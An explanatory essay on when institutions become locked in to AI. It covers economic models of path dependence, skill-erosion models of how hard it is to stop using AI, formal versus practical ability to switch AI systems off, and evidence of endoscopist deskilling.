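# Institutional dependence on AI: when it becomes hard to reverse, and whether AI can strengthen institutions' defences

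## What it means for an institution to be locked in to AI

An institution with a public function, such as a court, ministry, army or hospital, depends on artificial intelligence if losing its AI systems would make its work clearly worse for some time. Economists, political scientists and AI safety researchers each study parts of this dependence. They share the worry that an institution that hands reading, sorting and sometimes deciding to machines may later want the work back and find that it can no longer do it.

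An institution here means any lasting organisation or system of rules and roles that serves the public, including the press and universities as well as the tax office. Institutions also watch one another through auditors, appeal courts, inspectors, security teams and reporters, who detect and correct error, fraud, attack and abuse of power. Together, these functions make up a society's institutional defences. AI can strengthen these defences, but they can also come to depend on it.

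A hypothetical benefits agency receives 12,000 claims for disability allowances a week. It used to employ 480 trained assessors, who read the medical reports and settled about 25 claims each per week. Now an AI system reads the reports, drafts an assessment and proposes a decision, and 120 assessors check the drafts. If the system stopped working, those 120 people could settle about 3,000 claims a week by hand. The agency therefore depends on its AI, but this does not settle whether it is locked in.

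Path dependence is the influence of earlier choices on which later choices are practical or possible. The agency already shows this, because each year that it did not replace retiring assessors made AI a slightly more obvious choice the next year. Lock-in is a strong form of path dependence, in which an arrangement is so expensive or difficult to leave that it persists even when a better one is available. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, uses the term more strictly, for cases where a past choice puts the alternatives out of reach. For institutions, how much a return would take is usually more informative than whether it is possible, because with enough money and years almost any agency could hire and train assessors again. The cost of return is everything an institution must spend, rebuild or give up to do a task without AI.

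### How an early lead becomes permanent

The standard model of lock-in comes from a 1983 working paper by the economist W. Brian Arthur, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued it, the paper went through 14 rewrites over six years before becoming the 1989 article that economists now cite.

Users arrive one at a time in random order, and each permanently chooses option A or option B. An option's payoff is a base value plus r times the number of users who have already chosen it. The value of r is positive when use improves the option, for instance because experience with it leads to better versions. There are two equally common types of user, and the base values differ between them.

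Suppose two suppliers offer claims systems to the benefits agencies of many regions. System A is good with scanned paper forms, and system B is good with long, contradictory medical files. Half the agencies handle mostly paper forms and lean towards A. The other half handle mostly difficult medical cases and lean strongly towards B. Each agency that joins a system makes it worth 2 points more to the next agency, so r is 2. This example follows the structure of Arthur's model, with made-up numbers.

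| Type of agency | Payoff of system A | Payoff of system B |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly paper forms | 10 + 2 × earlier adopters of A | 7 + 2 × earlier adopters of B |
| Mostly hard cases | 4 + 2 × earlier adopters of A | 11 + 2 × earlier adopters of B |

Averaged over the two types, the base value is 7 for A and 9 for B, so B is the better system for the country as a whole. If the first two arrivals are hard-case agencies, both take B, and every later agency does too, because even a paper agency now gets 11 from B (7 + 4) and only 10 from A. System A needs a longer run of early adopters. If the first four arrivals happen to be paper agencies, the next hard-case agency gets 12 from A (4 + 8) and 11 from B, so it takes A despite its own preference for B, and every later agency also takes A.

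Other orders of arrival lead to the same two points by longer routes. Arthur treats A's lead over B as a random walk between two absorbing barriers, points from which the walk never returns. Here the barriers are a lead of four for A and a lead of two for B. In a fair walk, the chance of hitting one barrier first is the distance to the other barrier divided by the distance between the two. A, the worse system, therefore has a 2 ÷ 6 chance, or one in three, of taking the whole market.

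The subsidy needed to win an agency back to B grows as more agencies adopt A. When A has just locked in, with four adopters against none, slightly more than 1 point would bring the next hard-case agency back to B. Twenty adoptions later, the same agency would need more than 41 points, because A would offer it 52 and B still only 11. Arthur concludes that small taxes and subsidies, the usual tools of economic policy, stop working once the process has locked in. He also concludes that even an observer who knows everybody's preferences cannot predict which system will win. The process is bistable, meaning that it has two stable end states under the same conditions, and past events determine which one it reaches.

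All this depends on r being positive. Where popularity makes an option worse, as when hydroelectric power becomes more expensive because builders have used up the good dam sites, both options survive and early chance events have no lasting effect. The two can also share the market if the benefits of learning level off. Claims that AI will lock institutions in therefore depend partly on r staying positive, and r could fall. A shortage of computing power could push prices up as use spreads, and a scandal over wrongly refused claims could turn agencies away from a popular system. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related criticism of accounts of gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over society step by step as AI takes over their roles. He argues that these accounts include the feedback that reinforces the trend but leave out the feedback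 that would slow it, such as political mobilisation. He counts lock-in itself among the social mechanisms that can lead to different futures.

### Typewriters and parliaments

The economic historian Paul David came to similar ideas by studying technical standards. His best-known case is the QWERTY keyboard, whose layout partly served to stop the keys of an early typewriter from jamming. Puffert's survey of the field, *Path Dependence*, retells David's account. Typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch-typing first on QWERTY machines, so offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had bought. The layout stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem.

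Puffert also lists the three conditions that David thought responsible: the parts of a system have to fit one another, users gain from having the same thing as other users, and the investment is hard to undo. The benefits agency meets all three. Its claims system has to fit the payment system and the appeals tribunal's file format. The agency gains when neighbouring agencies use the same software. David explicitly counted human capital, meaning what people have learned, as investment that is hard to undo. An assessor's ten years of practice is such an investment, whether in reading medical files or in checking AI drafts.

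David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, extended the argument to organisations. He argued, among other things, that shared experience gives people consistent expectations of each other, so they can coordinate without orders from the centre. A doctor who fills in the agency's form knows roughly what its reader will look for. If the reader has been a machine for a decade, doctors will have adjusted to the machine, and returning to human readers means changing the habits of people outside the agency.

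Political institutions may be even harder to change. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, argued that processes of the kind Arthur described are likely to be common in politics, and that some courses of action, once begun, are almost impossible to reverse. The Sunlight Foundation, in *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008), quotes his four reasons and finds that they apply easily to the US Congress. First, politics depends on collective action, so people gain little by acting alone. Second, it is dense with institutions, and citizens who dislike a rule can't simply choose another. Third, people in authority can use it to increase their own advantage. Fourth, politics is complex and opaque, which makes it hard to tell whether a policy has failed. The agency could easily face this fourth problem. If refusals rose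 after the AI arrived, the cause might be the system, a stricter law or a change in who applies, and assessors would keep retiring while officials argued about it.

### Is bad lock-in common?

Many economists are sceptical of lock-in. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out that "path dependence" covers very different claims. A choice may persist without doing harm, like parting one's hair on the left. It may also turn out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. There is a real failure to explain only when people know of a better, feasible alternative and still don't take it, and Liebowitz and Margolis thought such cases were rare.

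Liebowitz and Margolis criticised a second table of Arthur's, in which luck plays no part. Option A has a payoff of 10 for the first adopter, which rises by one point after every ten adoptions. Option B starts at 4 and gains three points per ten. Every newcomer who looks only at today's payoff takes A, although B would have the higher payoff once more than thirty people had adopted it. Liebowitz and Margolis asked why nobody looks ahead. If adopters can see the table and expect a crowd, they may all choose B from the start. If B has an owner, the owner can pay early adopters to join and recover the money from later ones, and since B creates more wealth in the end, its owner can outbid A's. They also found David's evidence for a rival keyboard layout dubious and put the rival's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most, too little to cover the cost of retraining. Puffert, who is mostly sympathetic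 to David, accepts that last point.

In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David replied that his critics were disputing the wrong question, because path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. A process is path dependent if it cannot escape the influence of its past, whether or not the outcome is bad. Puffert adds that foresight is poor in exactly the cases that interest historians, because a new technique can become locked in before anyone knows how well the alternatives would have performed.

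He also cites a harder case for the sceptics than the keyboard. British railways hauled coal in very small wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. The historian Peter Scott estimates that larger wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent. But the mines owned many of the wagons, and regulations obliged the railways either to carry them or to pay compensation. The small wagons disappeared only after the state had nationalised both industries. People could see that larger wagons were better, but rules written for an earlier period made them too expensive for anyone in a position to choose them.

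Arthur assumed that neither of two competing options had a promoter, and Liebowitz and Margolis answered that the better one would find a promoter. That remedy depends on ownership, so for AI in public bodies it looks weak when the better option is human skill. Companies with a great deal of money can sell a claims system below cost for three years and earn the money back afterwards. Nobody owns the practice of reading medical files by hand, so nobody will pay an agency to keep it up.

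Twenty years of using AI doesn't by itself show that an agency is locked in to something worse, because the agency may have kept using it because it works. Showing lock-in requires identifying a better arrangement and the cost of returning to it. For example, if returning to the older way of working would cost the agency 60 million and be worth 5 million a year more, the gain over ten years would be 50 million, and the agency should stay with AI. Over twenty years the gain would be 100 million, leaving interest aside, and staying would be a mistake. A minister who counts only the four years to the next election would see a gain of 20 million and stay anyway.

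### Supplier, tool, decision

People who argue about AI lock-in often mean different things by it. An institution can be tied to one supplier, to AI as a kind of tool regardless of who supplies it, or to an arrangement in which AI makes the decisions. These often occur together, but variations on the benefits agency example show that they don't have to.

The agency could be locked in to its AI supplier without being locked in to AI. In a hypothetical case, it has kept all 480 assessors, who settle every claim themselves and use AI only to search old cases. The supplier stores ten years of annotated cases in a format that no rival product can read, so switching to another AI company would mean annotating the archive again. But the agency could stop using AI next month with little disruption, since its staff know how to look up a precedent.

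If the agency had three interchangeable AI models from three companies, it could change supplier over a weekend. If its 120 assessors also decided each case themselves after reading a good summary, the agency wouldn't depend on any particular supplier or on AI to make decisions. But it would still depend on AI as a tool, because three-quarters of the claims would go unread without some AI to write the summaries.

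For the remaining case, suppose that parliament has given every claimant the right to an automated decision within a day. The agency owns its software, several firms could supply a replacement, and 480 practised assessors in the audit department re-decide samples by hand and could take over. But putting them back in charge would take an act of parliament, and claimants' groups like the speed of automated decisions while the finance ministry likes the predictable budget. The machine therefore keeps making the decisions for the kind of reasons Pierson describes, rather than because the agency lacks skills or suppliers.

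Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, use "AI lock-in" for excessive reliance that causes deskilling (people lose the ability to do a task unaided because a machine does it for them), reduces people's capacity to function independently and leaves society exposed when AI becomes unavailable or compromised. This is mostly lock-in to AI as a tool, and the definition includes its causes and consequences. They argue that it is already emerging in individuals, societies and nations, and that AI safety research has neglected it. They develop the argument through detailed scenarios of how such a process might run, which are not evidence of how far it has gone. Their definition would exclude the agency bound by the one-day rule, because nobody there has lost any skill.

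### Hospitals and electricity

Dependence is not a fault in itself. A modern hospital can't work without electricity, and training surgeons to operate without it would be a poor use of their time. The hospital accepts the dependence because the benefits are enormous and the risk is manageable. Everyone notices a power cut at once, and surgeons don't lose their skills by working under electric light. A generator supplies the same current as the grid, and staff can test it every month. The generator is a fallback, meaning a tested way of carrying on a function when the usual means is unavailable or no longer trusted.

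AI can differ on each of these points, though it does not have to. A claims system that starts to misjudge one group of illnesses still produces fluent assessments, so the failure may stay hidden for months. The natural fallback is people who can do the work, but their ability to do it tends to decline while the AI does it for them, whereas using a utility does not weaken its backup.

Human assessors make mistakes too, but 480 of them make different mistakes. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) makes the point that even an AI less biased than people can be a problem if it repeats one bias at scale, where many separate humans would have had many. If the appeals tribunal and the auditor use the same underlying model as the agency, all three may miss the same error. This is a shared failure, in which several checks fail at once for the same reason. A power cut can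 also affect all three, but a shared error can lead the auditor to approve accounts that are wrong.

Repair is different as well, because an agency that wants its old case-handling system back may find that its programmers, too, now work through AI. Schieferdecker (2026) argues in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* that as AI systems increasingly write, test and revise software, the ability to develop and verify it becomes a matter of a country's technological independence.

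None of this makes dependence on AI wrong in principle. If the system reads files more accurately than the assessors did, and the agency can detect its failures and keep working through them, the agency is in much the same position as the hospital.

### The right to switch off and the ability to

Most institutions that rely on an AI system have formal reversibility, the legal right to switch the system off. For example, an agency's contract may let it leave at thirty days' notice, or a minister may be able to suspend the system by signed order. Practical reversibility is the ability to carry on at an acceptable standard after switching the system off.

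After the minister signs, 12,000 claims still arrive each week, but the agency's 120 assessors can settle only 3,000, so the backlog grows by 9,000 a week. After eight weeks, 72,000 people are waiting for a decision about money they may need for rent, and the agency is looking for 360 more trained assessors, who are no longer available. A minister who can foresee this will not sign, and the supplier knows it. The agency still has the right under the contract, but it gains less by threatening to use it.

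Design can widen the gap. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* warns that builders may leave out human controls altogether, which would hamper recovery after an attack. Its examples are self-driving cars with no steering wheel and industrial control systems with no operator interface. The agency's equivalent is a claims file that exists only as data for the model, with no screen where a person could read it.

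Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply a similar test to a far more extreme outcome, the permanent disempowerment of humanity. They argue that delegating decisions to AI does not amount to permanent disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system and institutions capable of revising the arrangement. They warn that these safeguards could continue to exist formally but stop offering a realistic way to reverse the delegation. The test also applies on a smaller scale to the agency with 120 assessors, which has the decision rights but no replacement for the system.

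The agency bound by the one-day rule has the opposite mismatch. It has 480 people who could start on Monday but no legal power to let them.

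## How lost skill raises the cost of going back

The estimate that 120 assessors could settle 3,000 claims a week by hand assumes they are as good at the job as they were before the AI arrived. After some years of checking the AI's drafts they may not be, and switching off the system would then leave the agency with a smaller staff that also works more slowly and makes more mistakes. Several researchers published mathematical models of this process in 2026. In all of the models, lost skill can trap people in AI use, but how hard it is to get out varies, mostly because the models are based on different assumptions about how people learn.

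### Working with AI and without it

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a large population of people who all do the same task, either with AI or without it. Each person has a skill between 0 and 1, which is the quality of the work they could do unaided. People who work without AI earn a payoff equal to their skill, while people who work with AI earn b, the benefit of AI-assisted work, whatever their skill. If b is 0.6, AI-assisted work is worth 60 per cent of a full expert's work, and anyone whose skill is below 0.6 earns more by using AI.

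While people work unaided, their skill rises towards 1, and the remaining gap shrinks by a fixed share in each unit of time, so beginners improve quickly and near-experts slowly. While they rely on AI, they lose a fixed share of their remaining skill in each unit of time, so it falls towards 0.

Every so often, people reconsider how they work by looking at a randomly chosen colleague. If that colleague works the other way, they may copy, and they are more likely to if the colleague earns more than they do. At Lambiotte's standard setting, they copy a colleague who earns 0.5 more with a probability of 70 per cent. They compare current earnings, not what they would earn after switching. An AI user who copies an expert starts with their own eroded skill, so they may earn very little for a while.

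### Two thresholds

Suppose everyone is an expert and one person tries AI. That person earns b while everyone else earns 1, so other experts adopt AI only if b is above 1, meaning that AI-assisted work is better than their own.

Suppose everyone uses AI and has lost their skill, and then one person stops using it. Lambiotte calls this person a holdout. A holdout earns almost nothing at first. Practice helps, but nearly every colleague the holdout looks at uses AI, and the holdout may give up after any of these comparisons. The return to unaided work spreads only if each holdout wins over, on average, more than one AI user before giving up. Lambiotte proves that this happens exactly when the holdout's average skill over the time spent holding out is greater than b.

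A holdout's average skill is easy to calculate under weak selection, the limiting case in which earnings barely influence whom people copy. Copying is then close to a fair coin flip, so if people reconsider once a week, a holdout lasts two weeks on average. Suppose skill takes five weeks to adapt, meaning that a beginner reaches 63 per cent of full skill in that time. The ratio of these two times, rho (ρ), is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. The holdout's average skill is ρ/(1 + ρ), or 0.4 ÷ 1.4, which is about 0.29. The population therefore returns to unaided work only if AI-assisted work is worth less than 29 per cent of expert work. If people relearned twice as fast, ρ would be 0.8 and the threshold would be 44 per cent.

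| Time for skill to adapt | ρ | Return threshold, weak selection | Return threshold, standard selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 2.5 weeks | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The last column gives Lambiotte's values for the standard setting, where earnings influence copying. They are slightly higher because the least skilled holdouts give up first, so those who remain are more likely to have relearned some skill. He checked the value of 0.32 by placing 20 unskilled holdouts among 10,000 unskilled AI users. The holdouts' chance of getting the population to give up AI fell to zero as b rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

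When b is between 0.32 and 1, the population is bistable: experts remain experts and dependent people remain dependent. At a b of 0.6, everyone in a dependent population earns 0.6 with AI and would eventually earn 1 by going back, but they stay locked in. If skill never eroded, both thresholds would be 1 and the population would go back as easily as it adopted AI. Lambiotte describes the lost skill as a switching cost that people incur when they leave AI, not when they adopt it, and that grows the longer they have used it.

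### Fast forgetting and slow relearning

In the model, forgetting a skill quickly does not make a job harder to take back from AI. When Lambiotte let people lose and regain skill at different speeds, the return threshold depended only on how fast they relearned. Making erosion four times as fast left the holdouts' chances unchanged. After a long enough period of reliance, everyone has lost the skill, and from then on only the speed at which a holdout relearns it matters.

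How fast people lose skill matters earlier, while some still work unaided. With b at 0.6, a population whose skills have adjusted to its habits tips into full dependence once more than 59 per cent of people use AI. The tipping point rises to 71 per cent if skill erodes half as fast, and falls to 48 per cent if it erodes twice as fast. A profession whose members lose their skills slowly but need years to learn them would therefore tip late and then find it very hard to return.

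Studies of AI and skill mostly measure what people lose, and the next section covers their findings. Fewer studies measure how quickly experienced people regain a skill after years of AI use, though in this model that speed determines whether they can go back. Lambiotte recommends measuring both.

### Who still has the skill

Suppose a country's benefits agencies employ 1,000 assessors, of whom 700 work with AI and 300 without. 600 of them are fully skilled (a skill of 1) and 400 have no skill (0), so the average skill is 0.6. AI-assisted work is also worth 0.6, but the average alone may not determine what happens next.

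Whether a group returns to unaided work depends partly on which members are skilled. Lambiotte's simulations imply that the whole group returns if its 600 experts include all 300 of the assessors who work unaided and 300 of the AI users. If the experts are instead 60 of the unaided assessors and 540 of the AI users, everyone ends up using AI. In this setting, a given amount of skill has about three times as much influence when it belongs to someone who works unaided. Colleagues can see good unaided work and copy it, whereas an expert who uses AI earns the same as any other AI user and forgets a little more each week.

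Lambiotte tested how well different facts about the starting point predict the outcome of a run. The population's average skill predicted it correctly in about 86 per cent of runs. An approximation that tracked each group's average skill, and how widely skill varied within the group, was correct in about 97 per cent. A ministry that tested all its staff and published only one average could easily fail to tell whether a group is about to recover.

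### A few months of cheap AI

In the model so far, people change how they work only by copying someone, so a population made up entirely of experts could never discover AI. Lambiotte therefore has people pick a way of working at random one time in fifty. This narrows the bistable range to between 0.48 and 0.82, because a few people are always doing things differently.

He then asks what a temporary advantage, such as a period of low prices, would do. The population begins with little AI use and a benefit, b, of 0.6. The benefit jumps to 1.2 for a while, then returns to 0.6. When the increase lasted 15 units of time, every simulated population went back to unaided work. When it lasted 16 units, 30 per cent of the populations stayed with AI, and at 17 units or more, all of them did. If people reconsider weekly, 16 units is roughly four months.

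The critical length is about 37 units if skill erodes at a quarter of the standard speed and about 11 if it erodes at four times the standard speed. It is about 24 if people experiment on only one occasion in 200, because AI use then builds up more slowly. "Remaining on AI" means that most people still used it 400 units later, although a finite population would eventually leave AI by chance.

If assessors could choose their tools every week, the supplier in the earlier example, who sells below cost for three years, would be well past the four-month mark. But the four months depend entirely on the assumption of weekly choices, and Lambiotte did not calibrate the model to data. If assessors chose once a year, with everything else in proportion, skill would take five years to adapt and the same 16 units would be 16 years. Whatever the time unit, a temporary advantage probably has to outlast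 the erosion of skill before it has a permanent effect.

### What could weaken the trap

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) independently developed a very similar model in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, released shortly before Lambiotte's. Where the two models overlap, they give the same condition for bistability. This agreement suggests the algebra is right, but it is little evidence about real workplaces, since both models start from much the same assumptions and neither is fitted to data.

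Frigerio and colleagues give more attention to forces that oppose the trap, mainly crowding. AI-assisted texts and designs tend to resemble one another, so where originality matters, they lose value as more people produce them, and each new user makes AI slightly less attractive to the next. If this effect is stronger than the effect of lost skill, the two stable states disappear. Some people then use AI and others don't, and the share who do changes smoothly as AI gets better or worse.

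Crowding could plausibly protect newspapers and universities, which lose something when they all publish the same thing, but it is hard to see how it would protect a benefits agency. A decision on a disability claim loses no value by resembling other decisions, and the law may well require them to be alike. Institutions that exist to treat like cases alike have little of this protection. Frigerio and colleagues also find that more varied AI output, usually regarded as an improvement, weakens crowding and makes widespread use harder to reverse. In one comparison, greater variety lowered the benefit at which people abandon AI from 0.79 to 0.65 but hardly changed the benefit at which they adopt it.

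Another possible protection is a skill floor, a level below which AI users' skill never falls. With no crowding and a ρ of 0.4, their formula puts the return threshold at 0.29 if skill can fall to nothing and at 0.64 if it stops falling halfway. Crowding and a floor together can remove the trap. If the loss from crowding is 0.25 when everyone uses AI, and people keep to one way of working for about as long as their skills take to adapt, a floor of about 0.47 is enough to do this.

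The two papers seem to disagree about AI tools that keep users mentally engaged. Frigerio and colleagues expect such tools to weaken lock-in, because they treat engagement as stopping the decline in skill at a higher level. Lambiotte treats engagement as only slowing the decline towards zero, and so expects the thresholds to stay where they are. Which of them is right depends on whether the skill of long-term AI users levels off, and a study that tests people after three months can't show that.

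Both models also assume that AI-assisted work is equally good whoever does it, which is doubtful for assessors whose job is to catch the system's mistakes. Lambiotte tried a version in which skill also improves AI-assisted work. In a setting with some crowding, the width of the bistable range shrank from 0.24 to 0.05 when AI users kept 40 per cent of the value of their skill. So the trap is weaker the more experts get out of AI compared with beginners.

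When people keep to one way of working for a long time, they become either very skilled or very dependent. This divides the workforce, but it also weakens the trap, because the skilled people make unaided work look attractive. When people switch often, everyone has middling skill and the trap is close to its full strength. Frigerio and colleagues point out that researchers could find out which case applies by measuring how long people keep to their choice and how long an unpractised skill takes to lose half its value. If these are about six months and three months respectively, ρ is about 1.4.

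### Would recovery take centuries?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), three electrical engineers, propose a much gloomier model in *The enrichment paradox*. Its two variables are people's capability and the share of tasks they delegate to AI. Delegation grows whenever the AI is better than the people, and grows faster when others are delegating too. The title refers to the idea in ecology that a richer food supply can destabilise a system of predators and prey; in this model, better AI corresponds to the richer food supply.

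Park and colleagues' main result is a threshold in AI capability, measured as a fraction of expert performance. In simulations of 100 people, human capability stayed above 0.80 as long as AI capability was below 0.80. Human capability was 0.59 when AI capability was 0.85, 0.16 when it was 0.90, and 0.05 when it was 0.95. They place the threshold at about 0.85, where human capability falls most steeply, and between 0.82 and 0.92 under other settings.

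The threshold at which skills collapse depends partly on how much randomness the modellers put into their simulations. In the underlying equations without randomness, a fully capable population stays capable until AI completely matches experts, at 1. The collapse comes earlier in the simulations because random fluctuations cause individuals to lose their skills one at a time. The modellers call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis". They also estimate from exam-style tests that GPT-4 was already at 0.86 in 2023 and GPT-4.1 at 0.96 in 2025, but they call these upper bounds because tests may overstate performance in real work. If the estimates were accurate, AI would already have passed the threshold in many professions.

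Park and colleagues also claim that a society that delegates to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. This claim depends on their assumption that learning builds on what people already know, so someone with almost no skill learns extremely slowly. In Lambiotte's model, by contrast, a complete beginner improves fastest. Park and colleagues use a small constant, ε, to represent how much education can restart learning when no skill is left, and its standard value is 0.01.

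The assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't imply that recovery takes centuries. Park and colleagues say that at the standard learning rate of 0.05, regaining half of full capability from zero takes about 2,000 units of time. Even if learning stayed as slow as it is at the start, this would take only 1,000. In their equation, learning speeds up as skill returns, and solving it gives about 92 units. Their sensitivity analysis gives recovery times between 28 and 78 units. Under Lambiotte's learning rule, the same recovery would take about 14. The slow start therefore makes recovery several times longer than under Lambiotte's rule, which could be very serious for a hospital or an army.

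Loss and recovery also take more similar amounts of time than the claim suggests. At the paper's standard rates, capability takes about 150 units of time to fall from 100 per cent to 1 per cent under full delegation, and about 180 to recover from zero to 99 per cent under full practice.

These recovery times apply only after somebody has taken the AI away. While it remains available, people who have lost their skill keep delegating because the AI is always better than they are. Full dependence is therefore stable however weak the AI is, and the model has no equivalent of Lambiotte's return threshold. People in the model respond only to the gap between the AI's ability and their own and to how much others delegate, so nobody follows a colleague who has become good at unaided work. Lambiotte's threshold also falls to zero if people switch so often that everybody has the same skill, because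 no holdout then becomes good enough for others to copy.

In the simulations, AI outages preserved some human skill because they forced people to practise. With AI capability at 0.90, final human capability was 0.13 if the AI never failed and 0.35 if it was unavailable a quarter of the time.

Park and colleagues used more data than the others. They estimated how quickly people forget from studies in education, endoscopy, navigation and aviation, but they took only one measurement from each field, and any forgetting curve can be made to fit a single measurement. They also fitted their learning equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries in PISA, the OECD's international school tests, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. The equation has three parameters and accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation across 102 scores. School scores have many causes, though, and Park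 and colleagues say that the fit does not establish that technology caused the decline. The fit also does not test the threshold or the slow recovery. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their estimates of decay but not the predicted collapse.

### When everyone stops checking

In the models so far, people get trapped because they can no longer do the work, but *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes how they can get trapped while they still have the skill. Users can check AI output or accept it unchecked. Checking takes time, and the benefit of reliable information goes mostly to other people. Hila treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by not checking, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone checked. Once most people accept AI output unchecked, careful users produce less than the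 others and feel pressure to stop checking too.

Hila replaces the fixed base value in Arthur's payoff equation with the quality of the output divided by the effort it takes. Quality falls once many people have adopted the technology, because unchecked errors spread and users get worse at noticing them.

In a made-up example, a report produced with AI has a quality of 8 and takes 2 units of effort, so its base value, quality divided by effort, is 4. Each adopter adds 0.05 to the payoff, because working like everyone else is convenient, but lowers the quality of everybody's reports by 0.02. After 100 adopters, quality has fallen to 6 and the base value to 3, but convenience adds 5, so the payoff has doubled to 8 even though the reports are a quarter worse. Adoption continues as long as each new user adds more convenience than they take away in quality per unit of effort. In Arthur's cases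 of lock-in, by contrast, additional adopters never made the option itself worse.

Hila shows that such a trap is possible but gives no estimates of these quantities, so we don't know how common it is. A stubborn minority who keep checking may prevent full lock-in, or institutions may change the incentives with rules on disclosure, audits and penalties. Hila has considerable hope for such rules, but this assumes that the institutions setting them can still judge the work themselves, and an audit office that has delegated its own checking faces the same dilemma as everyone else.

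### From assessors to agencies

The models by Lambiotte, by Frigerio and colleagues and by Park and colleagues describe individuals who each decide how to work. In a benefits agency, by contrast, the director can order all 120 assessors to work by hand from Monday, without waiting for a colleague's success to persuade them. The finding that unaided experts count three times as much as experts who use AI therefore matters much less there, because an order can put both groups to work on the same day. The assessors would still need time to relearn the skills they had lost.

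One could apply Lambiotte's model to whole agencies that watch and copy each other. The holdout is then an agency that abandons AI. The outcome depends on how long it can tolerate poor results compared with how long it needs to rebuild its skill. Suppose rebuilding takes three years. If the agency typically gives up after two years, the weak-selection formula gives a return threshold of 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 0.40. If a law protected the attempt for ten years on average, the threshold would be 10 ÷ 13, or 0.77. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that political patience can matter as much as training.

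Unlike the people in Lambiotte's model, institutions can also plan. A director who knows that three bad years will be followed by twenty good ones can ask for money to cover the bad years. So the models probably exaggerate lock-in for an institution with a long planning horizon and a secure budget, though they may be more accurate for one whose minister thinks in four-year terms.

The individual models may be too optimistic about recovery. New assessors learn largely from experienced ones, so an institution's capacity to train depends on how much skill it has left, much as Park and colleagues assume. Suppose each skilled assessor can train one newcomer a year. An agency with 120 skilled assessors would return to its old strength of 480 in two years. If only 15 of the 120 can still decide a claim unaided, the number has to double five times instead of twice, which takes five years. If none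 can, the agency has to find a teacher elsewhere before it can start rebuilding.

Records are one such source. Park and colleagues argue that training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships maintain ε, the small constant from which relearning starts, and they recommend keeping it above about 0.10. By their equation, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.10 cuts the time to regain half of full capability from about 92 units to about 45. They offer no measurements of ε for any real institution. How much trainees can learn from records is also unclear. They could practise on an archive of old claims that included the assessors' reasoning and the results of appeals. If the archive instead held ten years of decisions drafted by the AI, they would mostly learn to decide as the AI does.

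These models leave out hiring, since skill in them grows only through a person's own practice. An agency can recover years of lost skill in a month by recruiting 50 experienced assessors, and can lose it as quickly when 50 retire, even if none of them had forgotten anything. Hiring makes going back much easier for a single agency if its neighbours still work by hand. If all the agencies adopted AI in the same few years and stopped replacing the people who left, there would be no experienced assessors left to recruit.

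## What has been measured about skill loss at work

Researchers have measured how much skill people lose to AI in only a few occupations, usually over months or even minutes. They have hardly measured how fast people regain that skill, although in Lambiotte's model a return to working without AI depends on that speed.

People use "deskilling" to mean three things. In the benefits agency, an assessor who once decided claims from the medical file may find she no longer can after five years of checking AI drafts, though she may need only practice to recover the skill. A recruit who joined after the AI arrived may never have learned how, and so needs a teacher as well as practice. The whole staff may also have forgotten how to run a paper archive, which does no harm if the agency has no paper left. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, uses the word only for the first case, in which a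 skill someone had fades through disuse.

### Endoscopists in Poland

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, who averaged about 28 years of experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Late in 2021 the centres installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. It ran only on some days, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

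In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI, or 22.4 per cent. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This observational study compared one season with the next, so anything else that changed in between could also explain the result. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and doctors who were doing far more examinations may have hurried. Data on how long they spent inspecting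 the bowel would help to settle this, but Budzyń and colleagues had none.

With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent without it a few months earlier. If the AI helped and nothing else had changed, the rate should have risen, so this is another sign that the patients or the working conditions had changed. Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that randomised trials overstate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in those trials do worse unaided work once they are used to having it.

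The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4, a drop that could easily be chance. Rates fell furthest at the two centres that started highest, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by ordinary ones. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the objections of critics who find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

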